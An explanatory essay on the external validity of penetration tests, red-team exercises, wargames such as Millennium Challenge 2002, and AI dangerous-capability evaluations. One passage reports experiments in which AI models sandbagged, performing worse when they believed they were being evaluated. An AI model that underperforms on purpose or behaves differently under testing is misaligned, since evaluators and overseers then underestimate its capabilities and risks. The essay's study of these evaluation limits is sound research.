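# What penetration tests, red-team exercises and wargames teach about the external validity of AI evaluations

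## Staged attacks and the meaning of external validity

A staged attack is an authorised attempt to do what a burglar, a hacker or an enemy army might do, so that defenders can learn from it before a real attack. Companies hire outsiders to break into their networks, armed forces fight imaginary wars over maps, and nuclear power plants let a mock assault team try to reach the reactor's safety equipment. More recently, AI developers and government institutes have begun to stage attacks in which an AI system plays the attacker, to find out whether a new model could do serious harm. All these exercises take place under arranged conditions, so their value as predictions depends on how far their results hold outside those conditions. Methodologists call this the problem of external validity.

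### Kinds of staged attack

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope and time, to find weaknesses. In the usual definition, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the protections of a program, a computer system or a whole network. Testers mostly look for combinations of small weaknesses that give more access than any one of them would. The test can also show how sophisticated an attacker would need to be, and whether the defenders notice. NIST also describes limits that would not bind a real attacker. An organisation may forbid particular tools, confine the work to certain hours, or have the testers stop where the next step would cause damage. Testers also have little time. *Under the Hoodie*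 (2020), a survey by the security company Rapid7 of 206 of its own engagements, found contracts that ran from about 35 to 150 hours.

A red-team exercise is an authorised attack that imitates a particular adversary and tests how defenders detect and respond. NIST's glossary describes it as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, so the exercise tests people and procedures as well as computers. Rapid7 says the client's normal detection and defences stay on throughout. The company compares an ordinary network assessment to a 150-point car inspection and a red-team engagement to a crash test. Red-team engagements made up only about 3% of the engagements in the survey.

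A wargame is a staged conflict in which people make decisions for opposing sides and rules or umpires determine the results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) treats the players' decisions as central because they shape events, which in turn shape later decisions. A control team, called the white cell, runs the exercise, sets its rules and decides outcomes. In free play, each side may choose its own actions and either may win, whereas in a scripted game the white cell fixes actions or outcomes regardless of what the players decide. People use wargames to train commanders, try out plans and inform decisions. According to the handbook, a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and a single run may teach a false lesson.

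A force-on-force test is a live exercise in which guards defend a site against a mock attack with simulated weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its version in *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. Inspectors first work through attack scenarios on a mock-up of the plant, looking for gaps in the guards' strategy. A mock adversary force then attacks the real site and tries to reach, and pretend to destroy, enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. A second security force plays the defenders while the plant's normal force stays on duty. The defenders are tested against the "design basis threat", which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes as the adversary that plant owners must be able to protect against. A pass shows that the guards stopped a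 mock adversary of that description, but not how they would do against a stronger one.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out, or help someone carry out, a seriously harmful act. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how evaluators set a threshold of ability that would make severe harm possible, then measure the system on proxy tasks that give evidence about that threshold. They need proxies because they cannot let an amateur build a bioweapon to see whether the AI helps, but they can test a model on the steps of synthesising a pathogen. For hacking, a common proxy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built to be attacked in tests. Some ranges include an active defender, a person or program that watches the network during the attack and responds. An uplift trial instead compares how well people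 do a task with and without AI help. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes evaluating whether a model has dangerous capabilities from evaluating whether it is inclined to use them for harm.

### Internal and external validity

The distinction between internal and external validity became standard through a handbook chapter on educational research. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) defined internal validity as whether the treatment made a difference in this instance, and called it the basic minimum without which nobody can interpret an experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings and measures to which the effect generalises. In a staged attack, internal validity means that the result is right for the test itself. If the team reports a break-in, it did break in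 by the route it describes, and not because an organiser had left a password exposed by mistake. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, targets, times and settings.

Whether a limit on a test makes the result wrong or creates a problem of external validity depends on what the tester claims to have measured. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) illustrates this with a token limit, a cap on the amount of text that an AI agent may process during a task. If evaluators claim to measure what a model can do, and the cap stops a capable agent halfway, the score is wrong. If they claim only to measure the model with these tools and this budget, the score is correct, but applying it to a model with a larger budget raises a problem of external validity. The same distinction applies to a penetration test limited by an 80-hour contract.

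Campbell and Stanley had causal effects in mind, the difference that a treatment makes. Uplift trials measure such a difference. Most other staged attacks yield only a success rate, often from a single attempt and with no comparison group. A definition by the economist Charles Manski, quoted in Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2015), fits these better. Under this definition, an experiment has external validity if its outcomes have the same distribution as those of the actual programme. For a staged attack, real attackers would have to succeed against real targets about as often as the testers did.

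*External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) uses generalizability for an inference from a sample to the population it came from, and transportability for an inference to some other population. A firm that tests twenty servers, picked at random from a client's four hundred, can generalise to the four hundred. Somebody who uses a result from a cyber range as a forecast for hospitals is transporting it, since the range was not drawn from a population of hospitals. Transporting a result is harder, and prediction from staged attacks nearly always requires it. Findley and colleagues list the respects in which the two situations may differ: the units studied, the treatments, the outcomes measured, the setting, the time, and the mechanism that produces the effect. Time deserves particular attention because only later events can verify an inference about the future, and for most staged attacks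 no comparable real attack ever follows.

Campbell and Stanley warned that improving internal validity can reduce external validity, and vice versa. A white cell that fixes the order of events makes runs orderly and comparable, but removes the choices that a real opponent would have made. Campbell and Stanley's list of threats also includes reactive arrangements, which are features of an experiment that make people behave differently than they would outside it, as when guards know that an attack is coming. Commercial pressure can also threaten validity. Michel (2017), a professional tester, argued in *The Validity of Penetration Tests* that companies which need a certificate have reason to draw the scope narrowly. He described an engagement in which two internet addresses stood for the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. The findings may well have been right for those two addresses,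 but they could not show that the rest of the infrastructure was secure.

### From a success rate to a risk

A staged attack estimates the chance of success given an attempt, under the conditions of the test. Real risk depends on more than that. If *i* stands for each possible target, the loss to expect over a year is

expected loss = Σ *aᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *dᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is the number of attempts on target *i*, *pᵢ* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *dᵢ* the damage that a success does. The exercise supplies an estimate of *p*, for one target or a handful. It contains no information about *a*, the attempt rate, because the organisers decided that the attack would take place. It also contains no information about which targets real attackers prefer. Often it says little about *d* either, since the testers stop before they break anything.

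Security writers sometimes assume that attackers will do whatever they can do. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, reports the usual justification, that many computer exploits take almost no resources to try, but few people would dispute that much of what can happen never does. The same gap between what can happen and what does happen exists for AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task is, by itself, little evidence of when the system will attempt it.

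An invented example shows how much the choice of target alone can matter. Suppose that a certain attack succeeds 60% of the time on networks that nobody is watching and 5% of the time on networks with an active defender. Suppose also that 30% of real networks are unwatched. The average chance of success over all networks is

0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 5% = 18% + 3.5% = 21.5%

No actual network has the average 21.5% chance of falling. In discussing experiments on AI training, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states that an average effect is externally valid for a particular unit only if that unit's effect equals the average. A tester would report 60% for an unwatched network, nearly three times the average, and 5% for a watched one, less than a quarter of it. Neither result would reflect a mistake in the test, and an analyst who knew the mix of real networks could reweight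 the results.

Even the correct average may be the wrong number, because attackers do not have to pick targets at random. An attacker who can tell from outside which networks are unwatched, and will settle for any of them, has a 60% chance of success. One who cannot tell but tries ten networks, chosen at random and independent of one another, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.785¹⁰, or about 91%. If instead a single company runs all ten networks and watches either all of them or none, the chance falls to about 58%. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, which is watched, has a 5% chance.

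Taking damage into account can reverse the conclusion again, because the 5% that looked negligible may account for most of the risk. Suppose a break-in at a watched network does ten times as much damage as one at an unwatched network, since people probably guard what is valuable. If targets are chosen at random, watched networks then account for only about one in six successful break-ins but about two thirds of the expected loss.

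### What a success proves and what a failure proves

Herley argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. If someone claims that a system will be broken into, without saying when, a break-in would prove the claim, but no period without one could refute it. Herley's example is his own six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer, which he had used for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show whether the password is safe or unsafe. His larger complaint is that security advice piles up because no observation can ever show that a precaution was unnecessary.

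Staged attacks have the same asymmetry. One successful break-in proves that a break-in is possible, but a failed attempt shows only that this team, with these tools, did not get in during the time it had. In the invented example, a tester who attacks ten watched networks once each will fail at all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even though each attack has a one-in-twenty chance of success.

A failed attack still provides some information, and it provides more when the attackers were skilled and had plenty of time. According to NIST's control on penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a test can determine how well a system resists adversaries within specified constraints, including time, resources and skills. The finding is sound when reported with those constraints, but becomes misleading when a summary shortens it to "the testers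 could not get in". Michel wants readers to ask how many hours the testers worked, and whether a system passed only because time ran out.

A successful attack also needs careful interpretation. It proves that the attack is possible under the conditions of the test. If the organisers supplied a working account or switched off the monitoring, it proves what an attacker can do from that starting point. This conclusion also depends on the test being internally valid. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks can overstate ability, for instance when test questions have leaked into the training data, and can understate it when a model fails for some incidental reason.

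Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the asymmetry for AI systems in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody can tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise holds that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

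Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle. When the worry is misuse by people, evaluators need to find only what malicious users could get out of a model, not everything latent in it. If evaluators are better at this than any likely attacker, perhaps because they can work with a version that has had no safety training, their failure to draw out a dangerous ability is meaningful evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations reach that standard, and evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). The exception also does not cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

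### Which side is under test

A penetration test examines the defences of a client's own network, using a tester to stand in for adversaries nobody has met yet. The client therefore has to worry about whether real attackers resemble the tester. An AI capability evaluation examines the attacker instead. The model is the real one, or close to it, but the test network stands in for all the systems the model might one day be turned against, so the evaluator has to worry about whether real networks resemble the test one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that evaluations struggle to approximate complex, interactive environments, and counts this as a limit on their external validity.

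A failed attack means something different when the test is of the attacker rather than the defence. In a penetration test, the client hopes the attack failed because the defence is strong, though the tester may have been weak or hurried. In a capability evaluation, the welcome explanation is that the model is weak. A strong defence is then a reason to distrust the result, because a model that fails against a hardened range may still get through the networks of ordinary businesses. Poor elicitation is another reason. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists missing tools, conflicting prompts, rigid scoring and unwarranted refusals among the things that keep a capable agent from showing what it can do.

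A model may also do poorly on a capability evaluation because it is holding back, a rival explanation with no real counterpart on the defence side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. A model could sandbag selectively if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Human defenders also behave differently when they know the date of a test. Their extra vigilance makes the defence look stronger than it is, while a model that holds back makes the attacker look weaker than it is, so both errors understate the risk.

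AI evaluators can compare models more cleanly than companies can compare yearly penetration tests, because a cyber range can stay the same from one model to the next. Campbell and Stanley warned that a change in the measuring instrument can be mistaken for a change in the thing measured. If a company hires a more skilled tester next year, its network may look worse even if it hasn't changed. Still, neither score translates directly into a chance of success against a real company.

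Penetration test results and AI evaluation results also go out of date in different ways. Once a client repairs the weakness that a penetration test found, the result no longer describes the client's network. An AI developer gains nothing by repairing the range, since the model would still have the same ability on other networks. Even if the model and the range stay the same, a failed attack can stop being good evidence of what the model can do once someone gives it better tools or prompts.

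## Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a wargame that the US military ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, partly in computer simulations and partly with live troops. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted, meaning one in which the separate armed services took part together. It is best known for its first days, when the side playing the enemy sank much of an American fleet. The organisers then revived the ships and within days had taken most decisions away from the enemy commander, who wrote down each restriction and how much he thought it distorted the result. His list shows in unusual detail how changing the conditions of a test alters what anyone can infer from it.

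### Three purposes in one event

Congress had ordered the exercise to explore the problems that US forces would face in wars after 2010. In *Millennium Challenge*, which draws on interviews with most of the senior officers involved, Zenko (2015) puts the cost at $250 million. About 13,500 service members took part, at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force, Blue, fought Red, a rogue commander in a Gulf state. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led Blue's team of 350, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led Red's team of 90.

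The exercise tested "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting that its advocates hoped would end wars in weeks instead of months. This approach depended on two other concepts. Under effects-based operations, commanders would choose military, diplomatic and economic actions for their combined effect on the enemy, not only to destroy his forces. Operational net assessment would combine intelligence from separate agencies to estimate each action's likely effects, so that Blue's staff could anticipate the enemy's moves.

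General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its experiments, explained their aims at a press briefing afterwards, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan said the event was first and foremost an experiment, and that the organisers had built it around an exercise scenario so as not to waste the troops' precious training time. Its stated purpose in the official directive was to "demonstrate and assess" the concept. The same three weeks therefore had to test the concept, demonstrate it and train troops.

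These purposes conflict. An experiment has to allow the idea to fail, a demonstration is a disappointment if it does, and training stops being useful once one side is dead. The planners' definition of success did not resolve the conflict, because it covered validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept but not rejecting it. Money was also at stake. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a preview from July 2002, reported that the Defense Department and Congress would use the data to judge the force's effectiveness. Cash later remarked that the services listened very carefully once politicians linked such experiments to budgets.

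Van Riper had reason to want a guarantee of free play. In the previous year's exercise, as Zenko tells it, the white cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never learned where they were. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper complained and was promised that the next exercise would be free and honest. Just before it began, Kernan said publicly that it was free play and that Red could win.

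Accounts differ on how well the concepts had done before 2002. Kernan said that 39 smaller experiments and other events had made the command highly confident in them. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, recall that smaller tests had gone so badly that independent analysts recommended scrapping the concepts, and that the command got rid of the analysts. Both men had worked on the adversary's side of the exercise, so they were not neutral either.

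### The opening strike

The white cell skipped the 17 days before the start, when Blue's forces travelled to the region, and did not let Red lay mines or attack ships on the way. Blue therefore began with a carrier group and an amphibious group (the ships that carry a landing force) already inside the Gulf. This spared Blue a dangerous passage but put the fleet in narrow water within reach of Red's missiles.

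The fullest account of what followed is *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report that Red's commander, Van Riper (2002), finished three days before the exercise ended. Nate Jones, then a researcher at the National Security Archive, a non-profit that seeks the release of government records, requested the report in 2013. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it. Van Riper describes receiving a declaration with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July, which he assumed was when the invasion would begin. He had already tried twice to open talks, without success. He decided to strike first.

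Red prepared in ways that Blue's electronic surveillance could not easily detect. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights instead of radio. On 26 July Red rehearsed the attack over land, with about two thirds of the planned aircraft, and saw no reaction from Blue. According to a commentary based on leaks, which the U.S. Naval Institute published that autumn, small boats had also moved among the American ships until their presence looked normal. The signal to attack was a code word in the daily call to prayer.

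In Zenko's account, Red attacked with missiles fired from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and with a swarm of speedboats full of explosives. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in five or perhaps ten minutes. Bell admitted that Red had sunk his navy.

Accounts differ on how many ships Blue lost, partly because they count different things. Zenko's figure of 19 covers the whole attack and includes the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Another widely cited figure, 16, counts only the warships that the cruise missiles sank (a carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships) and leaves out those lost to the small boats afterwards. The white cell's official count was four. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* reports that, under this ruling, all the other ships returned to the game.

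A table in Van Riper's report compares this ruling with the judgement of a retired naval officer who had 30 years in surface warfare and had commanded a group that teaches sailors damage control. He went through the hits and judged that the ships destroyed or put out of action would have included major warships and four amphibious ships. The white cell listed many of the same vessels as fully operational, and the four ships it accepted as destroyed included no major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says the white cell worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

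### Faults that helped Red

The expert's judgement depended on the simulation that produced the hits, and the simulation had faults. The organisers had linked 42 programs that the services had written for their own purposes. One fault was discovered in time for the expert to allow for it. The way the programs were linked prevented some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles that Red launched from the air. When the expert excluded every hit by an air-launched missile, only one of the lost ships, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived.

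That correction deals with one of at least three faults. Kernan described the others to reporters. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes close to the American coast, and when the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to match, the virtual fleet jumped from beyond the horizon to within sight of Red's shore. Red attacked at about that time. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defence because the program kept firing at civilian airliners and merchant ships. Kernan thought this might explain the losses to cruise missiles, but he had not yet seen an analysis.

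If he was right, the defences were switched off, and the popular version, in which Red's missiles overwhelmed the most advanced naval defences in the world, is at least partly wrong. It is hard to know how much weight to give his account. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post highly critical of Van Riper, attributes the disaster to the same two faults, but its author concedes that the command's 752-page final report does not give them as the cause and that he could not establish which of several conflicting stories was true.

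The navy ran its own experiment within Millennium Challenge 2002, and its analysts found another source of error. Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003), in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet Final Reconstruction and Analysis Report*, note that the people at the simulation consoles had to fight their ships as if in real combat. A ship could therefore be lost because an operator handled it worse than a real crew presumably would have, even if the command arrangements under study had worked.

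The navy's objection that it would never fight so close to shore also needs qualifying. The Naval Institute commentary points out that distances in the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Gulf, are very short anyway, which made it so suitable for a surprise attack by small boats. The commentary suggests that moving ships would have been harder to hit all at once, and that if Red had hit only one at first, the rest might have defended themselves.

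### What the first days could show

The best-supported finding of the opening days concerns intelligence. An assessment dated 15 July had already recorded Red aircraft practising over water in a way consistent with timing missiles from ships and planes to hit a valuable American vessel simultaneously, which was close to what Red later did. Cash, who could see both sides, said that he knew the strike was coming, that Blue's commander sensed it, and that Blue's staff had no idea. He blamed operational net assessment, the tool that was supposed to warn them.

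The faults in the simulation do not affect this result, because the staff failed to foresee the attack before anyone fired a missile. The result also concerns the concept being tested, and comes from the officer who had developed it. Cash noted, however, that the organisers had told the staff to use the new tools but had left the old planning procedures in place, so the combination may have caused the failure.

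The strike supports a much weaker conclusion about the fleet. One game cannot show how probable such a loss is, and here even the plausibility of the loss depends on distances and defences that were wrong. Red's commander, Van Riper, was also unusually able, and Kernan had picked him for that reason. The Naval Institute commentary observes that dictators tend to distrust brilliant officers. Even if the exercise had measured the chance of success against Van Riper, it would not have been the chance against a typical opponent.

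Later naval fighting suggests that the simulated fleet would probably have stopped some of Red's missiles if its defences had been on. From late 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen fired missiles and drones at merchant ships and warships in the Red Sea. US destroyers shot down many of them, and through the end of 2024 the navy reported no hit on any of its ships. But the Houthis mostly fired single weapons or modest groups at crews who had known for months that they were under threat, whereas Red fired everything at once, from several directions, at a fleet that was not expecting it. A fair comparison would need a massed first strike in narrow water. Fighting in the Gulf would match the geography better, but once a war is under way a fleet is no longer open to the kind of surprise on which Red's plan depended.

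### From free play to a script

Kernan learned of the strike by telephone while real soldiers and marines at several bases waited to carry out a landing. He ordered the white cell to refloat the ships, and later told Zenko that he did not have much choice because the landing was a central part of the exercise.

The reset alone would have done little to weaken the exercise as a test, because resets are common in wargames and Blue applied what it had learned when Red attacked again. A more serious change followed on 29 July, when the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending instructions on military matters to the officer who played Red's chief of staff. The stated reason was that Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landing, so Red's simulated forces had to change to fit the live events.

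Van Riper reproduces the white cell's messages. One listed which of Red's anti-aircraft and coastal missile batteries should switch on their radars, which makes a battery easy to find and destroy. Red was to leave the radars on and absorb the expected attacks, then turn off any surviving batteries before the landing. In another message that day, the white cell discussed adjusting the number of Red troops at the objectives and silencing a battery that lay too near the route of the parachute drop. According to Zenko, the white cell also forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft. Van Riper protested to Kernan, who told him that he was playing out of character. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

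The rules for night-time operations changed three times in three days. At first Red could not start a significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning. The message of 29 July gave Blue more freedom than Red, although Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night. On land, Red would not initiate combat, "but Blue may".

Chemical weapons were the core of Red's plan for fighting a stronger enemy. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use the nerve agent sarin the next day if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused, saying this did not fit the character written for the Red commander. Van Riper objected that the command's own specialists had clearly made the character ready to use chemical weapons in exactly that case. When his successor asked again on 1 August, the white cell refused again, this time saying that Blue's response would involve information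 too highly classified for the exercise. Kernan gave reporters a third reason, that real troops would have had to wait for the contamination to clear and there was no time for that. Two days after the second refusal, Blue's senior adviser took control of where Red's chemical weapons were located.

On 5 August Blue's planners found they could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands from the Red troops still holding them. The white cell told Red to write a surrender for two of the islands, so that Blue would have to attack only the other two. Van Riper saw three possible reasons for Blue's difficulty: Red might have been too strong from the start, operational net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation might have left Red with troops Red should have lost. Only the second would count against the concept. Because the white cell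 arranged the surrender, it lost the chance to find out which reason was correct.

Even the simulated Red commander's death was scripted. When it became clear that Blue was hunting for him, Red's team placed him in the simulation on 1 August, but Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August the script gave Blue his location each day, and he died on 9 August, as scheduled.

### The graded list

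For each constraint, Van Riper noted how much he thought it would distort the assessment of the concepts. Such a list is a useful way to report the limits of a test. The table shows some of the most important entries, with the reason the white cell gave at the time.

| Decision of the white cell | Reason given | Van Riper's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Let Blue deploy to the Gulf unopposed before the start | Blue could not revise its orders in the interval | Moderate |
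| Kept Red from obscuring its commander's ties to his government | Blue's civilian agencies had too few people to respond | Significant |
| Barred Red from major attacks at night | Blue had too few staff and simulation operators for round-the-clock play | Significant |
| Refused to let terrorists shoot down a Blue transport aircraft | The computer running Blue's deployment was short of memory | Moderate to significant |
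| Refused the chemical attack | Out of character, then too highly classified | Significant |
| Replaced the Red commander's decisions from 29 July | Blue had not created the conditions for its landing | Very significant |
| Had two islands surrender | Blue could not gather enough force for all four | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

Most of the reasons for these decisions were mundane, and a shortage of computer memory is little evidence of deliberate bias, but every decision restricted Red or helped Blue. If the practical problems had been unrelated, some of the remedies should have helped Red. They all favoured Blue because the white cell had to keep to a timetable, and only Red's successes threatened it. An organiser who intervenes only to keep an exercise on schedule can therefore bias the result as much as one who wants a particular side to win.

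The exercise's design gave Blue other advantages. Red's team had to document in detail every capability it wanted, while Blue had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until after 2007, the year in which the scenario was set. In one case that Van Riper worked out, Blue fired 117 ship-launched interceptors against ballistic missiles. The only suitable model would not be in service until 2008, when the navy expected its first 50. Even if all 50 had arrived a year early, Blue would have fired 67 missiles that did not exist. Van Riper concluded that nobody should infer anything from the success of Blue's missile defence.

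The grades are Van Riper's opinion, and he calls them subjective. The messages and the interceptor count are stronger evidence because they do not depend on his judgement. He also could not see everything from Red's side. In one entry he rated the near-absence of Blue propaganda as a significant problem, but added that the white cell later told him there had been plenty, which for some reason had never reached Red.

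### The organisers' case

Kernan's defence rests mainly on the exercise's time limits. The large transport aircraft for the landing were available for only 36 hours because they were needed for the war in Afghanistan, and the live part of the exercise could last about 17 days at most. In a real war, he said, commanders would take as long as they needed to prepare. Blue therefore landed earlier than it would have in a real campaign, and a Red victory over the landing would have been weak evidence of how such a campaign would go. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly defended the refloating, arguing that leaving the fleet sunk would have wasted the remaining days.

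Zenko argues that the popular story of a rigged game is misleading and comes largely from one man, Van Riper. Congress had demanded more than the exercise could deliver, the lines of authority were unclear, and the participants misunderstood the objectives. Van Riper thought the concepts were dangerous and set out to win outright to expose them, so he was not a detached tester. At a briefing, Kernan attributed the quarrel to a misunderstanding. He said Van Riper had judged the event as a contest between two forces, while the command was running an experiment. Kernan also regretted having used the words "free play".

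Kernan also denied that anyone had fixed the outcome in advance. He said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, that effects-based operations needed more work, and that the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet. This lends his denial some support, since an organiser set on proving the concepts right would be unlikely to admit these shortcomings. But according to Zenko, other officials told the press that every major concept had been validated.

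The command later agreed with Van Riper on the narrower question of scripting. In its final report, which the public could not read for years, it wrote that Red's free play was "eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", as quoted by Zenko, and that the scripting had ensured a Blue victory.

The navy's analysts had the opposite complaint. Gallup and colleagues objected that the organisers had chosen nearly complete free play, which made it impossible to reset the conditions and run the same situation again. It was also impossible to tell whether a plan had succeeded, because the written plans had little connection with what happened in the simulation. Van Riper and the analysts can both be right. The players had enough freedom to prevent controlled comparisons, and the white cell intervened too often for the outcome to reflect a real contest. The organisers gave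 up much of both internal and external validity, rather than gaining one at the expense of the other.

### What the later days could show

After 29 July, Blue was not facing an enemy who thought for himself, so its victory was not evidence that rapid decisive operations would defeat one. Van Riper concluded that the event was at best a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures.

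Some results depended less on the enemy. During the landing, Blue's commander directed his forces from an aircraft crossing the country, in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and was out of touch for only about 15 minutes. A scripted opponent does not invalidate this result, provided nobody was trying to jam the link. This is partly true of a raid that the organisers forced on Blue at short notice. Kernan said that they cared less about whether it succeeded than about how fast the staff could plan it, although planning is also easier when the white cell is clearing the route.

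Blue's failures in this period are more informative than its successes, because they happened under conditions that favoured Blue. Its sensors did not find the Red commander even after Red's own team had placed him in the simulation. Its planners could not assemble enough force for four islands, even after a week in which Red's air defences had exposed themselves as instructed. Van Riper judged that Blue was neither rapid nor decisive. It needed 23 days to bring in its forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end. Faults in the simulation may explain some of these failures, but the scripting cannot, because it helped Blue.

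Kernan said he would rather test concepts in simulation alone, where the organisers can stop, reset and repeat a situation until they have the data they need. Without troops and aircraft waiting, the white cell could have let the sinking of the fleet stand, recorded the result, and restarted with the ships over the horizon and their defences on.

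## Wargames followed by the war they played

The war that Millennium Challenge simulated never took place, so nobody can compare the exercise with a real war. Some older games allow that comparison because the countries that played them went on to fight. The US Navy spent two decades gaming a war with Japan, the Japanese navy rehearsed the Battle of Midway a month before fighting it, and the Pentagon gamed the bombing of North Vietnam in 1964, before the bombing campaign began. All these games have a reputation for predicting what happened. How much they deserve it depends on what people concluded from them before the fighting, and on how many other games have been forgotten.

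### The Newport games and the Pacific war

Between the world wars, students at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, fought imaginary campaigns on ocean charts and single battles on a game board. The naval historian Norman Friedman writes in a Hoover Institution essay that each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for a war against Japan. Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the college, commanded the Pacific Fleet in that war and returned to lecture in 1960. Another Hoover essay quotes him telling the students that so many people had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". Later versions of the remark usually make an exception for the kamikaze, Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships.

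Nimitz was speaking to students of his old college fifteen years after the war, and he was praising a large collection of games rather than a single forecast. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) provides a fuller check because it covers all the surviving games of the senior course, not just the few that historians usually discuss.

Friedman's best evidence of foresight is that the navy acted on some of the games' results before the war. Aircraft losses in the games were so heavy that the navy set up programmes to train large numbers of pilots. Carriers in the games often lost the use of their flight decks, so the navy wanted decks that crews could repair quickly at sea. In a 1922 game a student, Roscoe MacFall, arranged the fleet in circles so that it could meet an attack from any side. Nimitz, a fellow student, persuaded the fleet to try the formation, and by 1930 it was standard. The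 Big Game of 1933, which changed strategy the most, convinced the head of the navy that a fleet sailing straight for the Philippines would fail. He revised the war plan so that the fleet would advance in stages, seizing island bases on the way, as it did in 1943–45.

The navy chose the advance partly because of the game, so the advance is weaker evidence that the game predicted the war than it appears to be. The Hoover Institution essay on Nimitz treats this influence on plans as a strength, saying that the college used games "not to predict the future, but to build the future".

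Predicting Japan's strategy is a fairer test of the games, since Newport had no influence over what Japan did. The players concluded that Japan would hold back its battleships until aircraft, submarines and night torpedo attacks had worn down the American fleet. They relied more on arithmetic than on ideas about national character. Until 1936 Japan had nine battleships to America's fifteen. By the rule of thumb that a battle fleet's power grows with the square of its numbers, the ratio was 81 to 225, so Japan would have fought an early battle with about 36% of its opponent's strength. Japan did adopt roughly the strategy the players expected.

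Much else was missing from the games. No surviving game includes a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor, though in one of them submarines surprised the battle fleet at San Diego. Friedman attributes this to the college's method, which taught players to balance gains against losses, and to rules under which an alert defence would have inflicted heavy losses on the raiders. No game allowed for radar either. Players assumed that a carrier was probably doomed once enemy aircraft had found it, but in the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, radar-directed American fighters destroyed most of the attacking force. Battleships remained the decisive ships in the games to the end. Nobody at Newport foresaw that Germany would overrun Europe and leave the European colonies in Asia almost undefended, or that the navy would fight for months around Guadalcanal to protect Australia.

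Several of these errors came from assuming that the Japanese navy would act like the American one. The officers who played Japan were, as Friedman puts it, Americans provided with Japanese ships and bases. The US Navy had learned from the games that pilots would die in large numbers, so it trained replacements, and it took for granted that Japan was doing the same. Japan was not, and by late 1944 it had few skilled pilots left. American commanders still treated Japan's surviving carriers as a serious threat, and Nimitz made them the main target for his fleet commander, William Halsey. At Leyte Gulf that October, Halsey chased carriers that the Japanese were using as bait and left an invasion force exposed. The same mistake helps to explain why nobody anticipated the kamikaze. No one at Newport had imagined a navy for which suicide attacks made sense because its pilots could no longer hit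 ships in any other way.

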